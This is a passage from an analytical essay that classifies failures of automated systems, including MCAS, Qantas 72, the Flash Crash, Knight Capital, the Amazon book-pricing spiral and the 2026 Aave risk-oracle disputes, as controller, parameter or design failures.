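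Boeing's fix, which US regulators approved in November 2020, mostly changed the design. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The sensor check would have kept MCAS off on both flights, so the crashes were mainly due to a design failure, which the higher limit on stabiliser movement made more dangerous.

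Investigators also found that Boeing missed the danger of this setting because its simulator tests of unwanted MCAS movement did not reproduce the false sensor reading behind it. In flight, a false reading would also have set off several cockpit warnings at once, making it harder for the pilots to recognise what was happening.

### Qantas Flight 72

Qantas Flight 72 also involved false angle-of-attack data, but the aircraft's designers had included a check. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. It dropped again less than three minutes later. People who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured. The crew landed safely at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

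In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau said that one of the aircraft's three air-data units had started sending brief spikes of false data. In some of these, the unit had apparently labelled altitude as angle of attack. The flight-control computers compared the three units' values and were supposed to reject any that differed from the others. When they detected a spike, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

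This logic had a gap. If another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. This happened twice on Flight 72. Each time, the computers calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down to prevent one.

Changing the 1.2-second setting would probably only have changed which spacing of spikes got through. Airbus rewrote the filtering logic instead. The flight-control computers had worked as designed, so their part in the accident was a design failure.

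The air-data unit, however, departed from its specification. Whether the accident was therefore partly a controller failure depends on what counts as the controller. If the controller is only the flight-control computer, the unit is faulty equipment outside it, like the sticking valve. If the controller includes everything from the sensors to the tail, part of it malfunctioned, and the accident was both a controller failure and a design failure. Correcting either failure would have prevented the accident.

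The design failure in MCAS was much easier to trigger than the one in the Airbus computers. A single bad sensor, an ordinary event in aviation, was enough to trigger MCAS. The Airbus computers would command a dive only if an air-data unit had a rare fault and also produced two spikes with almost exactly the wrong spacing. The bureau knew of only three such faults in more than 128 million hours of the unit's operation, and only the one on Flight 72 led to a dive like this. Investigators never found out what triggered the fault.

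### Who writes the record

In the three cases with full official investigations, the software that gave the dangerous commands followed its design. Settings contributed to two of the accidents, but changing a number alone would probably not have prevented any of the three. The Waymo school-bus case also fits this pattern if the new predictions met their specification. In each case, a rule or number that seemed reasonable became dangerous when combined with something else, such as a limit on braking, a false reading or a new way of predicting traffic.

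Seven cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. In each one, somebody publicly described a priority, a limit or a piece of logic, which makes bad settings and bad designs more likely to appear among them. Ordinary coding mistakes may be easier to find before release, or may appear in a recall notice only as a "software error".

The Waymo cases have a further bias because the company under suspicion wrote the filings. Waymo decides which incidents belong to a defect, when its chronology begins and how much to explain. None of the four filings has an entry for the cause, so the explanations come from the descriptions of the defects and remedies. Those descriptions may be accurate, and Waymo is fairly candid in the school-bus filing about how its own update created the problem. But outsiders can't check the filings against the specification, the settings or the driving logs.

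A recall can also help a company with its regulator. According to *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, NHTSA cited the utility-pole recall, a later recall over chains and gates, and Waymo's openness when it closed an earlier investigation of 22 incidents. This gives Waymo a reason to report problems that it can describe and fix quickly. Problems that it can't yet explain may take longer to appear in the record, or may appear with possible causes joined by "and/or".

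## Which was it in market failures?

A trading program operates among others whose owners have chosen their own rules and numbers, so a setting can be harmless for years and then do harm because of somebody else's setting. This probably happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, and certainly in 2011, when two booksellers' software priced a biology book at $23.7 million. In 2012, by contrast, the brokerage Knight Capital lost money because its software departed from its design.

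Like the thermostat, these programs followed fixed rules without comparing options, but the same definitions apply.

### Nine per cent of the volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated for five months. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a market in which traders were nervous about Greek debt and buy orders for the main share-index future had already fallen by more than half since the morning.

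That future is the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund company that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller gains when the index falls. At 2:32 p.m., one company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The staff report does not name the company, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

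The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Such programs are common. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in the London Review of Books that they sell more when the market is busy because a sale should then move the price less. The 9% target therefore depended on the belief that high volume means plenty of willing buyers.

The belief was wrong that afternoon. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and seldom hold much. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. The selling program counted these trades as volume and sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to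 their holdings.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program kept selling until about 2:51, when it had sold all 75,000 contracts.

### A small model of the feedback

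A simple model can illustrate how the program's own sales could speed it up. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, and let V be the volume that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose each contract it sells appears m times in the volume, once for the original sale and m − 1 times as other traders pass it on. The total volume is then V + mS, and in the next minute the program sells:

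next S = 0.09 × (V + mS)

If sales settle, S is the same from one minute to the next. Solving for it gives:

S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m)

As m rises, the denominator shrinks and sales increase. The denominator reaches zero at m = 1/0.09, or about 11.1. Above that value, each contract sold leads to the sale of more than one other contract in the next minute, so sales grow until the order runs out. The table assumes that V is 20,000 contracts a minute.

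| Times each contract appears in volume (m) | Sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle at about 1,980 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | Settle at about 3,270 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | Rise towards 18,000 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | Grow without limit | 8 minutes |

Lowering the target percentage reduces the settled rate more than proportionally, because it also weakens the feedback. With m at 10, cutting the target from 9% to 3% reduces the rate from 18,000 contracts a minute to about 860.

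The model leaves out prices and treats V and m as fixed, though both must have changed from second to second. It also does not show that m was above 11 on the day. The 27,000 contracts traded for a net gain of 200 suggest much passing on, but many of those contracts came from other sellers. Feedback well below the threshold would still have made the program faster, as the row for m = 5 shows.

### Was it a parameter failure?

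The selling program followed its instructions, so this was not a controller failure. The remaining question is whether the program had another setting that would have prevented the crash.

There is good evidence that an alternative was available. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large using manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. According to the article quoted in *Flash Crash report released*, the bank Barclays Capital supplied the program and Waddell & Reed set its parameters. Even if this program had no setting for a price limit, the company could presumably have chosen a percentage below 9.

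It is harder to show that a lower percentage would have prevented the crash. The day after the report, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the seller by pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising.

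The 1.3% is not very informative, because it compares a 20-minute sale with a whole day's trading. The 5% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect this program's share to be low when volume was rising. The program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of current volume would be only 4.5%.

Total volume also includes contracts that traders were passing back and forth. The staff report gives net figures for traders who were building or reducing longer-term positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the gap. Its sale was therefore large compared with demand from longer-term buyers, though this doesn't prove that the market would have balanced without it,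 since falling prices may have attracted some of those buyers.

CME Group's point about the rising market is much harder to answer. The program sold about 35,000 contracts during the 13-minute decline and the other 40,000 in less than six minutes after the pause. With the same settings, it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery, so fast selling was not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

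### Other explanations for the crash

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to examine the high-frequency traders. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held, and classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. They measured how these traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. This pattern did not differ significantly between the fall and the previous three days, whereas slower market makers changed their behaviour.

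The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500, so together they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract order. This suggests that the buyers' programs were also working normally, with holding limits that were reasonable for each firm but too small for this sale. The selling program could still be at fault. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse.

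Weak links between markets may also have contributed. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis when they become cheap and sell the matching shares or funds, which spreads selling pressure over several markets. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in one market. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) found that the splitting of trade among many venues helped explain the most extreme price movements. If either is right, the same 9% target might have done little harm in a better-connected market.

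Eric Hunsader, the head of the data company Nanex, told Euromoney that the selling program was a red herring. He blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 of the program's contracts and then sold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at ten price levels. Nanex also argued that the program only waited for buyers to accept its prices, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

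In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders he planned to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, say that spoofing partly triggered the crash. The 2010 staff report's summary does not mention spoofing. Large false sell orders could have discouraged buyers just as the program needed them, so the program would still be a cause even if spoofing was another.

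Waddell & Reed's settings were most likely one of several causes of the crash. That would make it a parameter failure, even though CME Group is probably right that the orders were legitimate and followed normal market practice. There is strong evidence that the program behaved as configured, but only moderate evidence that different settings would have prevented the crash, because that depends on how thousands of other traders would have reacted.

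### Knight Capital

The American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a much clearer kind of failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had a program called SMARS that took a customer's order and sent it to the market in one or more smaller orders. An old part of SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

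In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code to them. Knight had no written procedure that required anyone to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

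This was a controller failure. Knight's design required all eight servers to run the new code and to stop when an order was complete. The seven correct servers demonstrated the intended behaviour on the same kind of order that same morning.

The specification has to be the intended design. The eighth server did exactly what its code told it to do, as almost any faulty software does, so if the installed code counted as the specification, hardly any programming mistake could be a controller failure. The flag is also a poor candidate for a bad setting, because "yes" was the correct value for the software that Knight meant to install.

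Knight's staff misjudged the cause and made the problem worse. The fault was that one server did not have the new code, but while the orders were still going out, staff removed that code from the seven servers that did. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well. The new code was the obvious suspect because it was the latest change.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

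A design failure made the loss larger. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop SMARS, so a lower limit would have made no difference. By the end, the unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Another safeguard restricted order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

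The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The SEC's order suggests that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54. The two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and the next day both prices were close to $2.8 million.

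Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the sellers' rules by watching the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

After n rounds, a starting price of P becomes P × 1.268ⁿ. A $100 book costs about $1,080 after ten rounds and about $14.6 million after fifty. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much.

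Both rules had plausible purposes. Profnath probably owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not own one and hoped buyers would pay more because of its better customer ratings. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fulfil an order, so it needed a margin over profnath's price.

Neither rule alone makes prices keep rising. If bordeebook had kept its price at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 every day. If profnath had stayed at $100, bordeebook would have charged $127.06. The growth depends on the product of the two sellers' multipliers, just as the stability of the security camera depended on its gain multiplied by its delay.

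Changing one of the multipliers would not have solved the problem properly either. Prices stay steady only if the two multipliers multiply to exactly 1, which is very unlikely when two sellers choose them separately. Prices rise without limit if the result is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. If profnath had chosen 0.78 and bordeebook had kept its multiplier, the rise would have stopped, but both prices would have fallen by about 0.9% in every round.

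A maximum price works much better. If bordeebook had set a maximum of $200, its price would have stopped there and profnath's at $199.66. Eisen notes that neither program had a built-in check for absurd prices. If the sellers could have set a maximum and did not, this was a parameter failure. If their software offered no such setting, it was closer to a design failure, although a seller who could change the multiplier could still have prevented this rise.

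### Whose parameter failure?

Each bookseller's situation included the other's pricing rule. For profnath, bordeebook's multiplier of 1.270589 was a fact about the market, and profnath could have stopped the spiral by choosing a different setting for its own rule. The same was true for bordeebook. The episode was therefore a parameter failure by both sellers, provided each had a suitable setting available.

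In the hypothetical crash with both a low score and a solver that timed out, the engineers had to correct both faults, but either seller could have stopped the price spiral alone. Dividing the blame by arithmetic would assign all of it to whichever seller the investigator chose to correct. The investigator needs another basis, such as who could see the problem and who could fix it most easily. Both sellers' prices were public, so either seller could have checked them. The dispute over Aave's losses in 2026 raises a similar question about who was responsible for two mismatched values.

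Waddell & Reed had less information than the booksellers. It could not see how many contracts the high-frequency traders were willing to hold, or what would make their programs sell. It could see the price, though, and a price limit would have protected it at least partly, without its knowing anything about the other programs.

Chiodo and Müller call events like these algorithmic collisions, and compare them to a dinner party. The host had learned never to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest had learned never to leave food on a plate, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating until somebody explained. Both customs are sensible, and examining either one alone would not reveal the problem. Chiodo and Müller also include Knight Capital among their examples, but it fits less well because one of the programs at Knight was not working as designed.

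The number of pairs of programs that could interact grows roughly with the square of the number of programs. Ten programs form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950, and larger groups can interact too. The owner of one program can't test it against all the others, many of which are secret. Programs that learn to set prices may also come to keep prices high together, even if nobody wrote a rule like bordeebook's.

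Hard limits are the obvious protection, since they work whatever other programs do. A minimum price for Waddell & Reed, a working cap on Knight's positions and a maximum price for either bookseller would each have reduced the harm or the risk of it. The exchange's safeguard in the Flash Crash was a limit of this kind, set to trigger if a chain of automatic orders was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, a little over half a per cent.

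But limits can also interact badly. While the E-mini was recovering on 6 May, a second crisis began in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but it made many of them stop at about the same time, and some then withdrew from the market completely.

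Customers kept sending orders to sell "at the market", with no minimum price. For some shares, the only remaining offers to buy were stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price to meet a duty to quote. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them all.

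## Why do experts disagree about the same failure?

In early 2026, two companies that managed risk for the cryptocurrency lending platform Aave disagreed about two incidents. Chaos Labs operated the automated systems involved, and LlamaRisk reviewed its work. In February, they disagreed about whether an interest-rate program had followed its specification, and outsiders couldn't check because Chaos Labs had not published the program's settings. In March, a false price cost borrowers about $1 million. The companies agreed on the important numbers but not on which part of the system was at fault.

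### How Aave sets interest rates

On Aave, depositors put cryptocurrency into shared pools and borrowers take loans from them. Programs on blockchains, which are public ledgers, run the pools, and holders of Aave's token vote on the rules. Borrowers have to deposit collateral worth more than their loans. If the collateral's value falls too close to the size of the loan, anyone can carry out a liquidation, which means repaying part of the loan and taking collateral of equal value plus a bonus.

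*Utilisation* is the share of a pool that borrowers have taken. At 85%, depositors can withdraw the other 15%. At 100%, they can't withdraw anything until somebody repays a loan or makes a new deposit. Aave therefore raises the borrowing rate as utilisation rises, slowly up to a threshold called the kink and steeply above it:

rate above the kink = slope1 + slope2 × (u − uₖ) / (1 − uₖ)

Here u is utilisation and uₖ is the kink. The rate equals slope1 at the kink and slope1 + slope2 at 100% utilisation, so slope2 is the penalty for using up the last of the pool. For WETH, a form of the cryptocurrency ether, slope2 used to be fixed at 20%.

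Many WETH borrowers use the loan to buy ether that earns a reward, post it as collateral and borrow again. Their profit margins are often only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. In Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025), a proposal that Aave's voters approved, the company argued that a sudden jump in the rate could make these borrowers all sell at once. It proposed a program that would start with a low slope2 and raise it only if utilisation stayed high. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) gives the published equations:

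above the kink: next s = s × exp(k × φ × Δt), where φ = (u − uₖ) / (1 − uₖ)

below the kink: next s = s × exp(−λ × Δt)

In these equations, s is slope2, Δt is the time since the last step, and k and λ set how fast slope2 grows and shrinks. The program then keeps slope2 between a floor and a ceiling. If the kink is 92%, utilisation is 96% and k is 0.05 per hour, then φ is 0.5, and in eight hours slope2 grows from 8% to 8% × exp(0.2), or about 9.8%.

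The optimising happens in advance, as it can with a central bank's interest-rate rule. Chaos Labs proposed discarding values of k and λ that exposed depositors to too much risk of loss, then choosing the remaining pair with the lowest penalty for high and unstable rates.

### The penalty that fell under stress

The program set slope2 to 8% for the main WETH pool, Ethereum Core. In February 2026, this happened:

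| Time (UTC) | slope2 | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 Feb | 8% | Utilisation stays between about 85% and 88% |
| 6 Feb, 07:00 | 8% | Utilisation passes the 92% kink |
| 6 Feb, 13:00 | 6.5% | The program lowers slope2 with utilisation at 95.42% |
| 7 Feb, 03:00 | 8.36% | The program raises slope2 for the first time |
| 7 Feb, 11:00 | 9.75% | It raises slope2 again |
| 7 Feb, 15:00 | 9.75% | Chaos Labs moves the kink to 94% and slope1 from 2.35% to 2.45% |
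| 13 Feb, 11:00 | 6.73% | The program has lowered slope2 in steps after utilisation fell |
| 14 Feb, 15:00 | 6.73% | Utilisation passes the new kink |
| 15 Feb, 02:00 | 6.73% | Utilisation peaks at 99.85% after one depositor withdraws about $139 million |
| 16 Feb, 10:00 | 9.15% | The program raises slope2 after 43 hours above the kink |

At the second peak, the pool could charge at most 2.45% + 6.73% = 9.18%. The maximum would have been 10.45% with slope2 at 8%, and 22.45% with slope2 at the old 20%.

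LlamaRisk argued that the program had departed from its specification. Above the kink, the published equation multiplies slope2 by a number greater than 1, so it can't turn 8% into 6.5%. Chaos Labs had also announced 8% as the minimum for this pool, and had promised in its proposal that limits would be "enforced mechanically, not heuristically". Yet slope2 stayed below 8% for up to 125 hours at a time, according to LlamaRisk, although the start and end times in its report for the longest period are only 101 hours apart.

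In a reply under LlamaRisk's report, Chaos Labs said that 8% was a starting value, not a fixed floor. It had lowered slope2 deliberately, because the rewards on staked ether had fallen and a higher borrowing rate would have pushed borrowers into a rushed exit. Slope2 then stayed at 9.75% for 97 hours because the program skips very small changes. During the second peak, the program was set to raise slope2 more slowly than usual. Chaos Labs added that the pool had performed well. Depositors withdrew more than 600,000 ether while borrowers repaid only about 340,000, but this caused no bad loans.

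### Testing the two accounts

Slower growth could explain why slope2 stayed at 6.73% during the second peak, but not why it fell during the first, because even with k at zero the equation leaves slope2 unchanged. The published equations could have lowered it only if the program treated utilisation as below the kink and the floor was lower than 8%. The first condition is possible, because Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* describes a program that uses averages over time, and an average can stay below the kink for hours after the latest reading has passed it. If either condition was not met, then somebody changed slope2 directly or the program malfunctioned.

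A limit on the program's updates doesn't explain the delays either. The program could change slope2 by at most 4 percentage points every eight hours. The largest change in February was 2.42 points, and the longest delays lasted far more than eight hours.

Some evidence from before the dispute suggests that Chaos Labs approved of the lower slope2. Chaos Labs' *Adjust WETH Interest Rate Curve on Aave V3* (2026), posted on 7 February, credits the program with already limiting the sharpest rate rises. We would not expect this from a company that had just discovered a malfunction. But the post describes an adjustment by the program, not the deliberate decision described in the later reply, and it doesn't mention 6.5%.

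Another of the company's posts is harder to reconcile with its defence. A WETH pool on a different blockchain, Plasma, did not have the program yet and used a fixed slope2 of 8%. Utilisation there had stayed between 99% and 100% for over 24 hours. On 16 February, Chaos Labs' *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (2026) called a maximum rate of about 10.5% "insufficient" and recommended a slope2 of 14%. The main pool had peaked one day earlier with a maximum rate of 9.18%.

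However, a low rate in a crisis can be a deliberate choice rather than a malfunction. In April, a theft involving another token pushed several WETH pools to full utilisation. By then LlamaRisk shared control of the settings with Aave Labs, the company that develops the platform. They cut slope2 to 1.5% in four pools, and *rsETH incident* (2026) explains that this would keep leveraged borrowers' positions viable. Chaos Labs had given a similar reason in February.

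It is also unclear how much harm cutting slope2 to 6.5% did. At 95.42% utilisation, the borrowing rate was 5.13%. It would have been 5.77% with slope2 at 8% and 10.9% with slope2 at 20%. LlamaRisk's 2025 study of WETH borrowers found that hourly repayments rose by about 4,000 WETH when the borrowing rate passed 4%, but found no significant effect at a rate of 6.5%. If borrowers behaved the same way in February, the difference between 5.13% and 5.77% probably had little effect.

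At the second peak, the maximum rate was 13.27 percentage points lower than it would have been with the old setting. Chaos Labs' publicly announced move from 20% to 8% accounts for 12 of those points, and the drop below 8% accounts for the other 1.27. If low rates did prolong the shortage, the announced change was mostly responsible. LlamaRisk had supported the program before its launch, although it asked in *Slope2 Parameter Adjustments for Risk Oracle Deployment* for a higher limit on each change, of 6 to 8 points every eight hours.

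### What would settle the February dispute

The public blockchain records slope2 after each change but not the calculation behind it. Several explanations fit the same record, and they lead to different verdicts on any harm that followed:

| What private records might show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Chaos Labs had lowered the floor, and the program followed its equations | Parameter failure |
| The floor was still 8%, and the program ignored it | Controller failure |
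| An employee set slope2 to 6.5% by hand | Parameter failure in the interest-rate formula, with no fault in the program |

Experts who blame the parameters assume that a higher permitted slope2 would have prevented the harm. An investigator choosing between the explanations would need the values of k, λ, the floor and the ceiling at each moment, the rule for skipping small changes, the utilisation figures the program used and a log of manual changes. They could then rerun the equations and compare the results with the public record.

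The investigator would also have to decide what the specification allowed. Under the approved proposal, Chaos Labs should recalibrate the floor periodically through a documented process. A lower floor was therefore permissible, but an undocumented change would have violated the proposal. The floor would still have been a setting, so any resulting harm would be a parameter failure by whoever chose it.

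LlamaRisk asked Chaos Labs to publish the settings and explain the fall, and another participant in the discussion suggested that one or two pages would be enough. Chaos Labs promised timely updates about future changes, but a copy of Aave's forum index archived at the end of May shows no posts in the discussion after 18 February. Chaos Labs had stopped working for Aave in April, and it posted an exit plan that included shutting down the program but didn't disclose its settings.

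One later clue favours Chaos Labs's account. LlamaRisk's *IRM Changes on Aave V3* (2026) lists the WETH settings in force just before the April theft. Slope2 was 6% on Ethereum Core and Linea, where the program first went live, and 8% on Arbitrum, Base and Mantle. The program's floor had therefore probably been set below 8% by April. This doesn't establish what the floor was on 6 February, but it makes a deliberate setting somewhat more likely than the program going below its limit. If the low slope2 did any harm, it was most likely a parameter failure, though the evidence is weak.

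### A price cap below the true price

The March incident involved a *price oracle*, a program that tells a lending platform what an asset is worth. The asset was wstETH, a token that represents ether earning staking rewards. It slowly gains value against a related token, stETH, as the rewards build up. If an attacker could make this exchange rate jump, they could borrow against value that didn't exist. Aave therefore caps the rate:

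cap = reference ratio + growth allowance × time since the reference date

The reference ratio should equal the true exchange rate on the reference date. In 2025, Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) warned that old reference ratios made the cap too loose to stop an attack, and proposed an automated agent to update them. Aave's voters approved the proposal.

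The agent made its first update on 10 March 2026, about two hours after its authorisation took effect, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an early report on the incident. The stored ratio was 1.1572 and was more than a year old. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that the agent calculated that the ratio should be 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days before the update. This was 6.1% higher, but the contract that stores the ratio allows an increase of only 3% every three days, so the new ratio was 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919. The contract did not limit changes to the reference date, which moved all the way to seven days before the update.

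The seven-day growth allowance was about 0.002, so the cap became 1.1919 + 0.002 = 1.1939. The true exchange rate was about 1.229. The table compares the actual update with three alternatives, using the same allowance.

| Reference ratio | Reference date | Cap | Position relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1572 (before the update) | Over a year earlier | Over 1.25 | Far above |
| 1.2282 (intended) | 7 days earlier | 1.230 | Just above |
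| 1.1919 (actual) | 7 days earlier | 1.194 | 2.85% below |
| 1.1919 (possible repair) | 20 weeks earlier | 1.232 | Just above |

The harm came from combining 1.1919 with a date seven days earlier, neither of which was dangerous in itself. The three numbers in the invented crash also caused harm through their combination.

Aave then valued every wstETH at 2.85% less than it was worth. A borrower's *health factor* on Aave is the value of their collateral multiplied by a safety percentage and divided by their debt. If it falls below 1, anyone can liquidate the loan. For example, a borrower with collateral worth $100, a safety percentage of 95% and a debt of $93 has a health factor of 95 ÷ 93 = 1.02. If Aave values the collateral 2.85% too low, at $97.15, the health factor falls to 92.3 ÷ 93 = 0.99, and the loan can be liquidated.

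Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, mostly within two minutes. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), the plan for repaying the borrowers, puts their losses at about 512 ether. The low valuation of their collateral accounted for 383 ether and liquidation bonuses for 130. Chaos Labs and another contractor corrected the price after about four hours.

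### Two accounts of the root cause

In its post-mortem, Chaos Labs called this a configuration problem caused by the contract's different limits on the ratio and the date. It said the agent's target values were correct and that neither the price cap nor the agent had a design flaw.

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply to that report, traced the problem to the agent. The contract's 3% limit was known and permanent, so the agent should have produced an update that worked within it. LlamaRisk added that Chaos Labs could have caught the mistake by simulating the update before sending it, or simply by checking that the new cap was above the current exchange rate.

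Chaos Labs came somewhat closer to this view in a reply to community questions under its *Post-Mortem*. It accepted responsibility as the operator and described an "integration gap" between the agent and the contract. It still called the event a rare edge case, because the ratio had not been updated for over a year. In an ordinary week the true exchange rate rises by less than 0.1%, so a 3% limit would never matter.

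The edge case was foreseeable, though. Chaos Labs had proposed the agent because reference ratios were getting old, and the ratio was already old when the agent first ran. A looser limit might not have helped. The original proposal suggested 5% every 14 days, but a 5% increase would have brought the ratio to 1.2151 and the cap to about 1.217, still 1% below the true rate.

LlamaRisk's account of where the fault lay is more convincing, since the contract applied a limit that the agent's developers could have read in advance. Whether this was a controller failure or a design failure depends on the agent's specification. Chaos Labs acknowledges in its post-mortem that the ratio and the date have to match. If the specification required every stored pair to match, the update violated it, and the losses came from a controller failure. But the published proposal doesn't cover the case where the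 limit blocks the ratio the agent tries to set. If the full specification had the same gap, the agent did what its design required, and this was a design failure.

A design failure seems more likely, because Chaos Labs planned to change the agent's method rather than just correct a mistake in its code. The agent would choose a date to suit whatever ratio the contract allowed, as in the bottom row of the table, and a separate check would reject any cap too close to the current rate. But repairs don't prove what was at fault, and LlamaRisk had no access to the agent's code.

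### One controller's output is another's setting

Both companies could be partly right about March, because the event involved two controllers in a chain. The agent chose the reference ratio and date, which the price cap then used as parameters. The price cap applied its formula correctly to those numbers, but other permitted numbers would have prevented the liquidations. This was a parameter failure for the price cap, which resembles Chaos Labs' description of a configuration problem, and a design failure or a controller failure for the agent.

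The interest-rate system had a similar chain. Chaos Labs chose k, λ and the floor. The program used them to calculate slope2, and Aave's formula used slope2 to calculate the borrowing rate. If the program did ignore its floor, the formula's bad parameter came from a controller failure. An investigator who writes "bad parameter" in either case still has to find out who or what set it, and then ask the same question about that person or program.

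Automatic setting also removes the chance that somebody has, when people change a number by hand, to notice that it looks wrong. The agent's update took effect without an independent check of the resulting cap, and liquidators responded to the false price almost immediately. The contract limited how fast the ratio could change, but that limit helped cause the harm.

### Who pays, and who takes over

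The label also affects who pays. TokenLogic planned to refund the borrowers from Aave's treasury, which belongs to its token holders. After some of the liquidators' gains were recovered, the net cost to the treasury was about 317 ether. One participant in the discussion supported the refund but demanded that the responsible contractor repay the treasury, arguing that contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test their work properly. Such a demand is easier to resist if the cause was a mismatch between two systems than if it was a fault in the contractor's agent.

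LlamaRisk also had an interest in the outcome. It used the two incidents to argue for the power to approve or block updates. When Chaos Labs left, LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) cited the incidents again, offered to take over Chaos Labs' work and said this would require a substantially larger budget. LlamaRisk had also supported both automation proposals before their launch. None of this makes its analysis wrong, and anyone can check most of its February figures in public records. But each company had a financial reason to prefer its own explanation, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the facts supported both explanations about equally.

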